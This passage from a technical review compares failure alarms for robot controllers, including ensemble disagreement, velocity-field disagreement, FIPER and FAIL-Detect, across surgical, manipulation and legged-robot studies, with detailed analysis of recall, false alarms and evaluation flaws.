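Failures may also be much rarer in ordinary use. Thach and colleagues' simulated robot lifted a layer of tissue off a kidney in 95 of 100 attempts, and their physical robot succeeded in all 15 attempts with a layer of foam. If 5% of tasks failed and the position alarm kept its recall of 90% and its false-alarm rate of 21%, its precision would drop from 83% to about 18%, so about four in five calls to the surgeon would be unnecessary.

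### Other tissues and other tasks

Thompson and colleagues kept the chicken thresholds for the bovine tissue, which differed in shape and density. The results were no worse:

| Alarm | Correct on chicken | Correct on bovine tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Rotation | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Either | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The improvement could easily be chance, and 20 trials per tissue are too few to reliably detect a moderate decline. But the thresholds clearly did not perform drastically worse on a new material, which is encouraging for a method that would otherwise need new trials for every kind of tissue.

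The position threshold did much worse on a two-arm task. A person controlled the left arm throughout, and the ensemble controlled the right one until an alarm sounded. In ten trials, the position alarm sounded seven times, but only one of those alarms was necessary, for a precision of 14%. The lower failure rate explains only part of this drop. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 21%, the nine successful trials would have produced about two false alarms instead of the six observed.

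The arithmetic flaw in the rule is one possible cause. If the person's arm did part of the work, the robot's own movements may have been shorter and the position variance lower from the start, so the variance could not fall much further. Thompson and colleagues say only that the threshold is too conservative for this task and needs recalibration.

The rotation alarm sounded once in ten two-arm trials, in the one trial that needed help. It raised no false alarms, although it had raised more than the other score on the one-arm task. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the rotation threshold transfers. However, the evidence for its recall comes from a single failure, and zero false alarms in nine successful trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 30%.

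A larger test on the same type of robot found much lower recall. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* adapted the change-in-disagreement alarm to three networks trained on human demonstrations. The networks performed four tasks, two in simulation and two on a physical robot. The alarm caught 103 of 320 failures (32%) and went off in 2 of 80 successful runs.

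Stricter thresholds explain some of the difference, since Thompson and colleagues accepted false alarms in a fifth of successful runs. But loosening the thresholds to allow 5% false alarms raised recall only to 34%. The scoring rule may also have lowered the measured recall, because a warning that ended before the failure began did not count.

Recall varied greatly between tasks, even though each task had its own alarm threshold. When the physical robot pulled back tissue, the task most similar to the chicken and bovine trials, the alarm caught 26 of 40 failures and gave one false alarm in 20 successful runs. It caught only 6 of 40 failures when the same robot inserted a small tube. In the simulated needle task, it caught 19 of 20 failures in which the gripper dropped the needle but none of the 20 in which the needle slipped in its grasp.

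## Assembly and packing by robot arms with a person on call

The surgical ensemble learned from random movements in a simulator, but most robot arms learn from human demonstrations, and people do the same job in different ways. One person closes the gripper early and another late, so networks trained on both may disagree when nothing is wrong. In tests by developers of competing alarms, ensemble disagreement matched a person's judgement of failure poorly and predicted failed tasks little better than chance. A 2026 study by researchers who favour ensembles got much better results by ignoring brief disagreement.

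### Alarms compared with a person's judgement

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) tested four alarms on a robot arm. The arm did nut assembly and threading in simulation, and coffee pod packing and gear assembly on physical hardware. A person watched a trained controller work and took over whenever the situation looked unsafe. The researchers then ran each alarm on the recordings and compared the time steps it flagged with those that the person's interventions marked as failures.

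Two of the alarms use ensembles, but neither relies on disagreement alone:

- *ThriftyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), sounds if the variance of the networks' actions is too high or if a separately trained network estimates a high risk of not finishing the task. They added the risk estimate because familiar states can be risky too.
- *PATO*, by Dass, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), combines the ensemble's variance with the variance of predicted subgoals, such as where a bowl should end up.
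- *MoMaRT* has no ensemble. Like SelfOracle, it measures how badly a network reconstructs the camera image.
- The *learned predictor* of Liu and colleagues imagines 200 possible futures, ten steps ahead. It sounds if they resemble the moments before earlier human interventions, or if they are far from anything in the demonstrations.

The first measure of agreement with the person is *intersection over union* (IOU):

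IOU = steps flagged by both ÷ steps flagged by at least one

If the person marks steps 100 to 119 and the alarm sounds from 110 to 129, the two ranges overlap on 10 of the 30 steps they cover, and IOU is 0.33. The second measure, *distance to closest intervention* (DCI), averages the distance from each intervention to the nearest alarm and from each alarm to the nearest intervention. With an intervention at step 100 and an alarm at step 80, both distances are 20. Another alarm at step 300 adds a distance of 200 and raises the average of the three distances to 80.

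Each cell gives IOU (higher is better), then DCI in steps (lower is better).

| Task | Learned predictor | ThriftyDAgger | PATO | MoMaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 0.28, 89 | 0.15, 95 | 0.09, 112 | 0.07, 173 |
| Threading (simulated) | 0.32, 30 | 0.04, 61 | 0.08, 47 | 0.08, 130 |
| Coffee-pod packing (physical) | 0.21, 38 | 0.09, 77 | 0.10, 48 | 0.10, 84 |
| Gear assembly (physical) | 0.26, 24 | 0.20, 32 | 0.12, 28 | 0.15, 53 |

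Even a reasonably good alarm can have a low IOU. If precision and recall per step were equal, the average IOUs would mean that both were about 42% for the learned predictor, 22% for ThriftyDAgger and 18% for PATO. Early warnings also earn no credit under IOU. In the example above, an alarm that sounded from step 70 to 89 and then stopped would score zero, although it started 30 steps before the marked failure. Under DCI, a near miss earns some credit, but early and late alarms are treated alike. PATO scored better than ThriftyDAgger on DCI in three of the four tasks, so which of the two is better depends on the measure.

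Like takeovers on the road, the person's labels are only a proxy for failure. Only one person took part in each task, and unlike the ensembles, the learned predictor was trained on human interventions. Some of its lead may therefore come from having learned when that person gets nervous. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 12 simulated and 10 physical tasks with five human operators, but its failure labels still came from interventions.

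### Success rates with help available

Liu and colleagues also measured a real outcome, how often the robot and the person together completed the task. An alarm prompted the person to start watching, and the person decided whether to take over. After each round, the researchers trained the robot's controller on the new data. The table shows success rates on the physical tasks.

| Task and alarm | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
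|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee pods, learned predictor | – | 83.5% | 92.5% |
| Coffee pods, ThriftyDAgger | 23.1% | 50.9% | 57.5% |
| Gears, learned predictor | – | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Gears, ThriftyDAgger | 44.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Even in the last round of coffee-pod packing, 42.5% of the ThriftyDAgger runs failed with a person ready to help. The request for help may have come too late or not at all, or the person may have been unable to prevent the failure. The success rate does not show how often each of these happened.

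The gap between the two methods also reflects more than the quality of their alarms. The learned predictor needs examples of interventions, so a person supervised its whole first round, and its controller learned from those corrections. The researchers kept the number of interventions similar across methods, but they do not report how many runs the percentages are based on.

Hoque and colleagues had reported 100% success for ThriftyDAgger with a person on call, in simulated peg insertion and physical cable routing. The drop to 57.5% could be because those tasks were different and perhaps easier, but it could also be because a competitor did not tune the method well. Poor tuning is less of a worry for PATO, because Shivin Dass, one of its lead authors, also co-wrote the 2023 comparison.

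### Why varied demonstrations cause false alarms

Liu and colleagues report that both ensemble methods raised many false alarms when the robot was grasping or releasing an object. They give no count, but a simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose +1 closes the gripper and −1 opens it. Some demonstrators closed it slightly earlier than others, so at one moment three of the five networks output +1 and two output −1. The variance of that command is 0.96. If each of the arm's six movement commands has a variance of 0.01, ThriftyDAgger's score, which averages the variance over all seven commands, is about 0.15 instead of 0.01. A moment later all five networks close the gripper. The robot grasps the object whether the gripper closes then or slightly earlier, so the higher score doesn't indicate a failure.

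ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate also caused errors. Its value for expected success tended to rise as the robot made progress, so a fixed threshold produced too many alarms early in the task and too few near the end. Disagreement didn't cause these errors, which is one reason ThriftyDAgger's results shouldn't be used to judge ensembles.

Another problem is that Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds by how much help the person is willing to give. With a budget of 5%, each threshold is the level its score exceeded in 5% of the robot's earlier steps. If new runs resemble the earlier ones and only 1% of steps lead up to a failure, at least four in five flagged steps will be false alarms, however good the score is.

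Demonstrations can also take entirely different routes. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) trained an ensemble to move a point past a circle, using some demonstrations that went round it clockwise and others that went counter-clockwise. The networks agreed along either path and disagreed far from both, as they should. They also disagreed where the two paths divide, although the demonstrations covered that spot well. This alarm is false because a robot that follows one network's plan passes the circle safely, unlike the swerving car in the earlier example, which might follow the average.

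PATO is meant to ask for help at such points. Dass and colleagues built it for recording demonstrations of many different tasks, where the robot can't determine whether the bowl should go on the plate or in the oven. In a study where 16 people used a physical arm in a toy kitchen, PATO asked for help correctly in 82% of cases. ThriftyDAgger rarely asked, and the robot carried out the wrong action in 48% of cases, about the same as picking one of two options at random.

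The 82% measures how often the robot asked for help when a person had to choose, so it is not recall for failed tasks. Dass and colleagues attribute it to the subgoal variance rather than the ensemble. All members of PATO's ensemble receive the same subgoal, which removes one harmless reason for them to disagree. Some of the requests PATO was designed to make would count as false alarms in a test with only one correct goal, like those of Liu and colleagues.

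### Disagreement and diffusion loss as predictors of failed tasks

Lee and colleagues measured real failures in simulation by letting the robot finish each run without help. Their controllers were *diffusion policies*, networks that start with random numbers and turn them into a movement by removing noise step by step. Such a network can learn both routes round the circle and produce either one, whereas a network trained on squared error tends to produce something close to their average.

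Their own alarm needs only one network. After the network has generated a movement *a* in situation *o*, the method adds noise to the movement again and measures how badly the network removes it:

loss = ‖target − f(o, √α_t × a + √(1 − α_t) × ε, t)‖²

Here ε is random noise, α_t sets how much of it is added at noise level t, f is the network's output, and the target is the correct output. The score is the average loss over 512 random draws of ε and t. Both routes around the circle appeared in training, so the network can restore either one, which keeps the loss low. In unfamiliar situations the loss should be high.

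For each task, the researchers trained controllers to succeed in about half their attempts and ran 100 trials. Each cell shows recall, then the false-alarm rate.

| Task | Five-network ensemble | ThriftyDAgger | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 81%, 69% | 95%, 79% | 88%, 23% |
| Pushing a block, one expert | 100%, 89% | 100%, 98% | 83%, 8% |
| Pushing a block, two experts | 29%, 10% | 58%, 34% | 100%, 48% |
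| Plugging in a charger | 22%, 73% | 26%, 69% | 68%, 18% |

Averaged over the four tests, balanced accuracy was 49% for the ensemble, 50% for ThriftyDAgger and 80% for diffusion loss. Disagreement therefore did no better than chance overall.

The two pushing tests suggest that varied demonstrations can also make an ensemble's alarm miss failures. The demonstrations came from two software controllers, one of which tended to turn the block clockwise and the other counter-clockwise. With demonstrations from one controller, the alarm sounded in almost every run, but with demonstrations from both, it missed 71% of failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the controllers' diverging plans produced high variance on the training data. The alarm threshold is set from that variance, so it would have been too high to detect many failures.

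The settings also changed between the two tests, so the second expert may not explain the whole difference. The threshold dropped from the 99th to the 90th percentile of the training scores, which made alarms easier to trigger, but the score now had to exceed it twice in a row.

The comparison probably understates what an ensemble can do. All methods used the same percentile and the same number of consecutive steps, and a threshold that triggers an alarm in 89% of successful runs is too low. AUROC would have shown whether any threshold worked. The results for plugging in a charger also contain an error. The paper reports an accuracy of 37% for the ensemble, but accuracy must lie between recall (22%) and the share of successes without an alarm (27%). Without that task, the ensemble's average balanced accuracy rises to 57%, still far below the 82% for diffusion loss.

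The researchers also used a physical arm to stack cubes and load bread into a toaster. They ran neither ensemble method on the arm, so their evidence about disagreement comes only from simulation.

### Waiting for disagreement to last

If harmless disagreement is brief, an alarm can be delayed until the disagreement has persisted. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that handles vials and beakers in a chemistry laboratory. Up to 15 networks controlled the arm, and an alarm handed control to a rule-based program. The threshold for each of seven action components was the 90th percentile of readings from successful runs. An alarm required high readings in eight of the last nine or ten steps, in more than two components at once. The second condition was added because grasping is inherently uncertain, and it would also rule out an alarm caused by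 the gripper command alone.

They report F1, which weights precision and recall equally:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 was 0.90 for lifting, 0.91 for moving an object to another instrument and 0.87 for inserting a vial into a rack. When one, two or three high readings were enough to trigger the alarm, F1 was 0.67 on every task. An alarm that sounds in every run gets the same score when half the runs fail. The disagreement scores were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the waiting rule. Eight steps take only 0.16 seconds at 50 steps a second.

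These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers appear to have chosen the rule on the same runs they report. Many lifting failures were also timeouts, and an alarm has more chances to sound in a long run than in a short successful one. Still, the results are far better than those of Lee and colleagues, and they suggest that much of the poor performance of ensembles elsewhere came from how researchers turned disagreement into an alarm. The demonstrations may also have helped. Jones and colleagues generated 4,000 per task from only ten human originals, so their style probably varied less.

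The handoffs raised the success rate from 64% to 98% for moving an object (five networks) and from 42% to 68% for inserting a vial (15 networks). It is unclear how much of this gain came from well-timed alarms, because the paper does not give the rule-based program's success rate on its own. In the lifting task, that program sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. Jones and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a physical arm, but the networks ran inside the simulator and sent the arm joint positions to follow. They do not report how many alarms or failures occurred in that demonstration.

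Two other studies compared requests for help on physical arms, with opposite results. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), a robot wiped a whiteboard, and the person changed the stroke they wanted from straight to zigzag. The robot requested less help with the disagreement alarm than with the paper's own method, which adjusts its uncertainty to the person's corrections. However, the "ensemble" was three samples from a single diffusion policy. Separately trained networks might not have done better, because the camera image didn't show that the person wanted a different stroke.

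Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, found that an ensemble alarm triggered too much human help. Their robot put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes, and its demonstrations covered both options. With the alarm, a person controlled the robot for 16% of the time in the cup task and 26% in the block task, compared with 10% and 6% when a person watched and decided when to step in. If the watching person gave as much help as the robot needed, at least three quarters of the help triggered by the alarm in the block task was unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and they measured the amount of help rather than how many alarms came before a failure.

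## Large generative policies for manipulation

Plain disagreement can be a poor alarm when demonstrations are varied, and the largest robot models learn from big collections of varied demonstrations. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues addressed this by comparing how two networks build an action instead of comparing the finished actions. Averaged over two simulated tests and one on a physical arm, their method detected about 63% of runs in which the robot actually failed the task and raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs. It gave far fewer false alarms than two detectors of unfamiliar images, but it missed most failures in familiar conditions and in one of the three physical tasks.

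### How a flow-based policy builds an action

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually take a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. Many recent VLAs generate movements by *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion method described earlier. The model starts with random numbers x and moves them step by step towards a usable action:

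next x = x + 0.1 × v(x, o, s)

The network outputs the velocity v, which is the direction and speed at which x should change. The velocity depends on x, on the observation o (the images, the instruction and the arm's position) and on the stage s, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action. With a step size of 0.1, the model needs ten steps to produce a *chunk* of upcoming commands. On the physical robot in this study, a chunk had 30 commands, and the arm carried out 15 of them before the model planned again. As with a diffusion policy, different starting noise can lead to different movements.

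### Comparing velocities instead of actions

Letting each network generate several chunks and averaging the distances between them can be a misleading measure of disagreement, because the average includes the randomness in each network's own choices. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), and two networks have both learned the two routes perfectly. Each picks a route at random, so their actions differ by 2 about half the time, and the average distance is 1. In a second, unfamiliar scene, one network always outputs 0.9 and the other always outputs 1.2. The distance is now only 0.3, although the networks have learned different things. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would sound only in the first scene.

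*Velocity-field disagreement* (VFD) avoids this by giving both networks the same unfinished action and comparing what they would do to it next:

VFD = average of (1/N) × Σ [s ÷ (1 − s)] × ‖v₁(x, o, s) − v₂(x, o, s)‖²

- x is the unfinished action at stage s, as one of the two networks builds it.
- v₁ and v₂ are the velocities that the two networks output for that same x, and ‖ ‖² is the squared length of the difference.
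- s ÷ (1 − s) is a weight that rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the halfway point and 9 at the last of ten steps.
- Σ adds up the N steps, and the average covers several random starts and, in larger ensembles, every pair of networks.

Two networks that have perfectly learned both routes output the same velocity for every x, so VFD is 0 in the first scene. It is above 0 in the second.

The weight comes from a proof by Römer and colleagues. Both networks start from the same noise distribution, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their unfinished actions is 0 at s = 0. It then grows at a rate equal to the weight times the average squared difference in velocity. Adding up this growth from start to finish gives the divergence between the networks' finished actions. The average of this divergence over all pairs is an approximate upper limit on the epistemic uncertainty defined in the opening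 section. The proof therefore explains what VFD measures, but a high VFD doesn't guarantee high uncertainty, because an upper limit can be far above the true value.

Training several large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained model on the same data, shuffled differently for each copy. Unlike the members of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles, these copies started from the same weights, and they may have inherited the same mistakes from the pretrained model.

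### Uncertainty and success on three policies

Römer and colleagues first tested whether the policies were less certain about tasks they performed badly. They used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. They measured uncertainty from the opening scene of each task and compared the tasks' ranking by uncertainty with their ranking by success rate. In the table, 1 means that higher uncertainty always went with lower success, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that higher uncertainty tended to go with higher success. The middle column shows a score that compares finished actions but starts both networks from the same noise.

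| Policy | Distance between sampled actions | Spread of actions from the same noise | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA (550 million parameters) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| X-VLA (900 million) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| FastWAM (6 billion) | −0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

FastWAM is a *world-action model*, which learns to predict video as well as actions. Its sampled actions were slightly further apart on tasks where it did better. But the correlation was only −0.03 when computed from the actual values instead of the ranks, so the distance between actions probably didn't predict FastWAM's performance in either direction.

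The middle column suggests that much of the trouble with sampled actions comes from the random starting noise. Using the same noise for both networks closed about two-thirds of the gap between plain distance and VFD, averaged over the three policies. The score in that column also differs from plain distance in other ways, so sharing the noise may not account for all of the improvement.

With only ten tasks, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The researchers averaged over 15 rounds of training and three repeats, but always used the same ten tasks. The policies had also been trained on three of the ten beforehand, because without that training they failed at all of them. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between familiar and new tasks. A more basic limit is that the opening scene can only show that a task is likely to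 be hard, whereas an alarm has to distinguish runs that will fail from runs of the same task that will succeed.

### Failures caught by two networks

For that purpose, Römer and colleagues computed VFD each time the policy planned a new chunk, using an ensemble of two networks, the one controlling the robot and one other. They took the highest score from each successful run in familiar conditions (20 runs per task in simulation and 10 on the physical arm) and set the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores, which allows about 10% false alarms in those conditions. They let the runs finish and counted an alarm as correct if the run failed.

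The three tests differed in how unfamiliar the conditions were. Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, used familiar conditions. LIBERO-Plus changes the LIBERO tasks, for example by moving the camera, dimming the light or rearranging the objects. The physical arm's tasks were to put a bowl on a plate, stack bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background.

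| Test | Runs | Success rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (simulated) | 200 | 20% | 38% | 11% | 64% |
| LIBERO-Plus (simulated) | 1,800 | 49% | 92% | 34% | 79% |
| Physical arm | 152 | 56% | 60% | 13% | 73% |
| Average | – | – | 63% | 19% | 72% |

The average recall is 63%. The main results don't include this figure, but it can be calculated from the average balanced accuracy (72%) and the average share of successful runs without an alarm (81%), which they do include, as 2 × 72% − 81%. Recall in the detailed results for the three tests (38%, 92% and 60%) also averages 63%.

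The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 10% on Push-T, where conditions matched those used to set the threshold, and more than three times as high on LIBERO-Plus, where they differed. Disagreement also caught nearly all failures when the camera, lighting or layout had changed, but only 38% when nothing had changed. The Push-T policy failed four times in five in familiar conditions, and most of those failures produced no alarm. Push-T also used a small policy trained from scratch, so unfamiliar conditions may not explain the whole difference between the two benchmarks.

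On the physical arm, about 67 of the 152 runs failed. The alarm would have sounded in roughly 40 of them and in 11 of the 85 successful runs, for a precision of about 78%. If only 5% of runs failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would be about 20%.

Römer and colleagues compared VFD with two alarms that use only the robot's inputs, not its actions: logpZO, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), and RND-OE, one half of a method called FIPER. On average, logpZO raised no alarm in 58% of successful runs and RND-OE in 54%, compared with 81% for VFD. Their balanced accuracies were 64% and 62%, so each had a recall of about 70%, compared with 63% for VFD. VFD did better overall because it raised fewer false alarms when the scene was unfamiliar but the robot could still succeed.

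That advantage was not consistent across the three physical tasks:

| Physical task | VFD recall | VFD false-alarm rate | VFD balanced accuracy | logpZO balanced accuracy | RND-OE balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 86% | 29% | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Stacking bowls | 64% | 1% | 81% | 68% | 77% |
| Brick in drawer | 30% | 10% | 60% | 71% | 67% |

VFD detected only 30% of the failures on the drawer task, and both methods it was compared with did better. Each task had only about 50 test runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but 30% is clearly too low to rely on.

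VFD's warnings also came later. On the physical arm, its alarms for failed runs sounded on average after 51% of the length of the longest run, compared with 14% for logpZO and 16% for RND-OE. The researchers also report a score that gives less credit for catching a failure the later the alarm comes. On this score, logpZO beat VFD on the physical arm (64% against 58%), and VFD's lead across all three tests shrank to about one point. Some of the early warnings were probably reactions to the fruit or the pan, which were in view from the start, rather than signs of a coming failure.

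### More networks, or fewer

Using four networks instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the physical arm from 73% to 78%. Römer and colleagues also tried versions that need less computation, which compare velocities at one late stage of the process instead of four stages, and for one candidate chunk instead of eight.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Time per plan, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
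| Four networks | 78% | 2.48× |
| Two networks | 73% | 1.53× |
| Two networks, one stage | 72% | 1.29× |
| Two networks, one stage, one chunk | 70% | 1.19× |
| One network and a noisy copy, one stage, one chunk | 68% | 1.17× |

One network takes 170 milliseconds to plan a chunk on a fast desktop graphics card, and four take 421 milliseconds. The arm carries out each set of 15 commands in one second, so four networks could finish planning in time if the robot planned while moving. Memory could be a bigger obstacle, since four copies of FastWAM would have 24 billion parameters.

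The gain from four networks is uncertain. Five points of balanced accuracy amount to catching about seven more of the 67 failures with no extra false alarms. The paper's error margins are one point or less, but they cover only the choice of runs used to set the threshold, not the small number of test runs. In the simulated ranking of tasks, adding ensemble members made little difference.

More surprisingly, the noisy copy in the last row of the table came within two points of a separately trained pair with the same low-compute settings. The copy is the robot's own network with random changes to its weights, so nobody has to train a second model. The researchers appear to have chosen the amount of noise from 64 combinations using the same runs they report, which would make the result look slightly better than it is. Even so, it suggests that much of what VFD detects is how sensitive one network's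 output is to small changes in its weights, and that training a second network may add little when the ensemble has only two members.

Both versions did much better on the physical arm than two scores computed from one network's sampled actions. The consistency score from Sentinel, an alarm that compares a policy's successive plans, caught 4% of failures there, and FIPER's entropy score caught 22%.

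### FIPER and FAIL-Detect

FIPER, a method by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, does not use an ensemble. It scores how unfamiliar the input is and how uncertain the policy's actions are, and raises an alarm only when both scores are high.

The detector, RND-OE, uses random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network can do this well only for observations similar to its training data, so a large error means that the scene is unfamiliar.

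The other half, *action-chunk entropy*, is the alternative to variance mentioned in the opening section. It comes from a batch of chunks that the policy generates for one observation. FIPER divides space into small cells and counts the share p of planned positions that falls into each:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If 32 plans split evenly between two cells, one on each side of an obstacle, the entropy is 1. If they scatter evenly over 16 cells, it is 4. FIPER adds up the entropies for all the steps in a chunk, then adds up recent totals so that a brief spike does not trigger the alarm.

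Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. Its average recall was 91%, its false-alarm rate 35% and its balanced accuracy 78%. Balanced accuracy was 74% with entropy alone and 67% with RND-OE alone. When either score could trigger the alarm, the alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 95% of successful runs. A stricter type of threshold lowered recall to 72% and the false-alarm rate to 16%, but balanced accuracy stayed at 78%.

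These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the time window and the type of threshold that gave the best results on the test runs. They did the same for the rival methods. The physical tasks had only 20 test runs each, so the 96% balanced accuracy for pushing the chair could easily be lower in a larger test.

The results on the block-sorting task are weaker. The hypothetical alarm from the opening section, which recognised every changed set-up perfectly, had a balanced accuracy of 63% on this task. On the same 400 runs, RND-OE alone reached 59%, and FIPER, which adds information about the robot's actions, reached 66%. FIPER still missed a quarter of the failures and gave false alarms in 43% of the successful runs.

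FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, is a framework that accepts different scores. It learns only from successful runs and uses a threshold that changes during a task. Its best score, logpZO, uses flow matching in reverse. A network learns to map between noise and the observations in successful demonstrations, and at runtime it maps each new observation back to noise. The score is the squared distance between the result and the centre of the noise distribution. This distance tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

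Xu and colleagues tested seven candidate scores on four simulated tasks, in which the camera sometimes shifted by 10 centimetres partway through, and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. With the best score picked separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

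Thresholds set in familiar conditions worked well in the simulator but not on the robot. With a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, some scores raised the alarm in nearly every run, including the successful ones. Setting the threshold on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but such runs are hard to collect before those conditions are known. The researchers also note that many of the falsely flagged runs were slow or jerky and arguably should count as failures. Counting them that way would raise the precision of the same alarms.

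Neither FIPER nor FAIL-Detect tested an ensemble. FAIL-Detect left ensembles out because they take a lot of compute and because random network distillation (RND) had outperformed them in earlier work. In the VFD tests, however, a two-network ensemble beat RND-OE by ten points on average. Lakshminarayanan-style ensembles that compare finished actions might not have done as well.

FIPER's 78% does not show that it is better than VFD, at 72%, because the tests used different robots, tasks and failure rates. The same measure can perform very differently under such different conditions. Action-chunk entropy had a balanced accuracy of 74% in the FIPER study but 61% in the VFD study, where the researchers had adjusted its settings. Even on Push-T, which both studies used, it scored 71% in one and 55% in the other. The FIPER version included blocks of unfamiliar shapes and used a different policy.

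The VFD study also tested the two halves of FIPER only separately. The combined alarm needs both scores to be high, so it cannot catch more failures than the weaker half. At the study's thresholds, this limits recall to 22% on the physical arm and 15% on Push-T. Even with no false alarms, balanced accuracy would be at most 61% and 58%, below VFD's 73% and 64%. On LIBERO-Plus, the limit on recall is 75%, which would allow a balanced accuracy of up to about 88%, so FIPER might have beaten VFD's 79%. Using FIPER's own thresholds and time windows could raise all of these limits.

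### A different kind of disagreement in OpenVLA

One 2026 study reports a poor result for disagreement, though not for ensemble disagreement. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, monitored OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on five simulated tasks. It succeeded in 57 of 100 normal runs but in only 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. They recorded the model's internal activations at every step and trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise the last steps before a failure. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, and "action disagreement" had 0.496, which is chance.

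Only one network produced that disagreement. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on several copies of the same camera image, each with a small random shift, and averaged the variance of the resulting actions. This measures how sensitive one model is to tiny changes in its input. Two separately trained networks could agree or disagree on every copy, regardless of this score.

The AUROC is also limited to comparing the last 15 steps or so before a failure with earlier steps of the same failed runs. A score that was 9 throughout every failed run and 1 throughout every successful one would identify every failure from the first step, yet its AUROC here would be 0.5 because it would not rise as the failure approached. The result of 0.496 therefore shows that sensitivity to image shifts did not distinguish the steps just before a failure from earlier ones. It does not show whether the score was higher overall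 in failed runs than in successful ones.

The probe's own figure is probably too high. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on separate runs of the same tasks, but with the same starting positions and random seed, so the test runs may have closely resembled the training runs. They say the result shows that the activations contain the information, not that the probe could predict failures in new runs. When the camera image shifted instead of being partly covered, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. The failure times also came from automatic rules that nobody had checked, which marked a failure when, for example, the robot dropped an object or went 25 steps without enough progress.

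The probe gave frequent warnings despite its high AUROC. With a threshold that 5% of steps in normal conditions exceeded, it averaged 3.32 warnings per run in those conditions. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 normal runs in the main test, but a person on call would still have received several requests for help in a typical run.

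## Walking robots: model error, falls and fallback

No study published by early December 2026 appears to report the precision or recall of ensemble disagreement for falls of a physical robot, although falls are easy to recognise and a test robot's fall costs far less than a car crash. The closest work either compares disagreement with a network's forecast error, which is only a stand-in for failure, or uses an ensemble to predict falls in simulation. Disagreement ranked forecast errors fairly well. But simulators with smaller short-range errors mostly produced controllers that could not walk, so disagreement might predict falls poorly even if it predicted forecast error perfectly.

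### Five forecasts from one shared network

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking controllers inside a *learned simulator*, a network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Later versions of the paper call the system RWM-U. The network predicts the robot's next state, 0.02 seconds ahead, from the last 32 states and joint commands. Each state has 45 numbers, including the body's speed and tilt and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. The network then uses each prediction as input for the next one, for 100 steps, or two seconds.

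The ensemble consists of five small output networks, called heads, on top of one large shared network. The forecast is the average of the five predictions, and disagreement is their spread. While a controller trains in the learned simulator, disagreement reduces its reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement

The penalty discourages the controller from exploiting places where the forecasts are wrong in its favour. When λ was 0.5 or less, controllers earned high rewards in the learned simulator, but outside it they often hit things or failed to walk. When λ was 2 or more, they mostly stood still or shuffled. A value of 1 produced a working gait. Disagreement must therefore have been high in at least some of the places where the forecasts were wrong. This evidence is about training, however, because the ensemble isn't needed once the controller is on the robot and so triggers no handoffs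 there.

Li and colleagues also state that disagreement "closely follows" the trend of the forecast error. They support this with a plot of the two curves but give no correlation coefficient.

For the hardware test, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking by a physical ANYmal D, trained a controller on the recordings and ran it on the robot. A video shows the robot walking, but the paper does not report the number of trials, the distance walked or the number of falls. The recordings came from an expert controller that never fell or collided with anything. An appendix notes that such data alone were not enough for fully stable training, partly because the data lacked labels for when the feet touched the ground, and that adding simulated data helped. It is therefore somewhat unclear how much the walking in the video depended on real data alone.

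### Good at ranking errors, bad at sizing them

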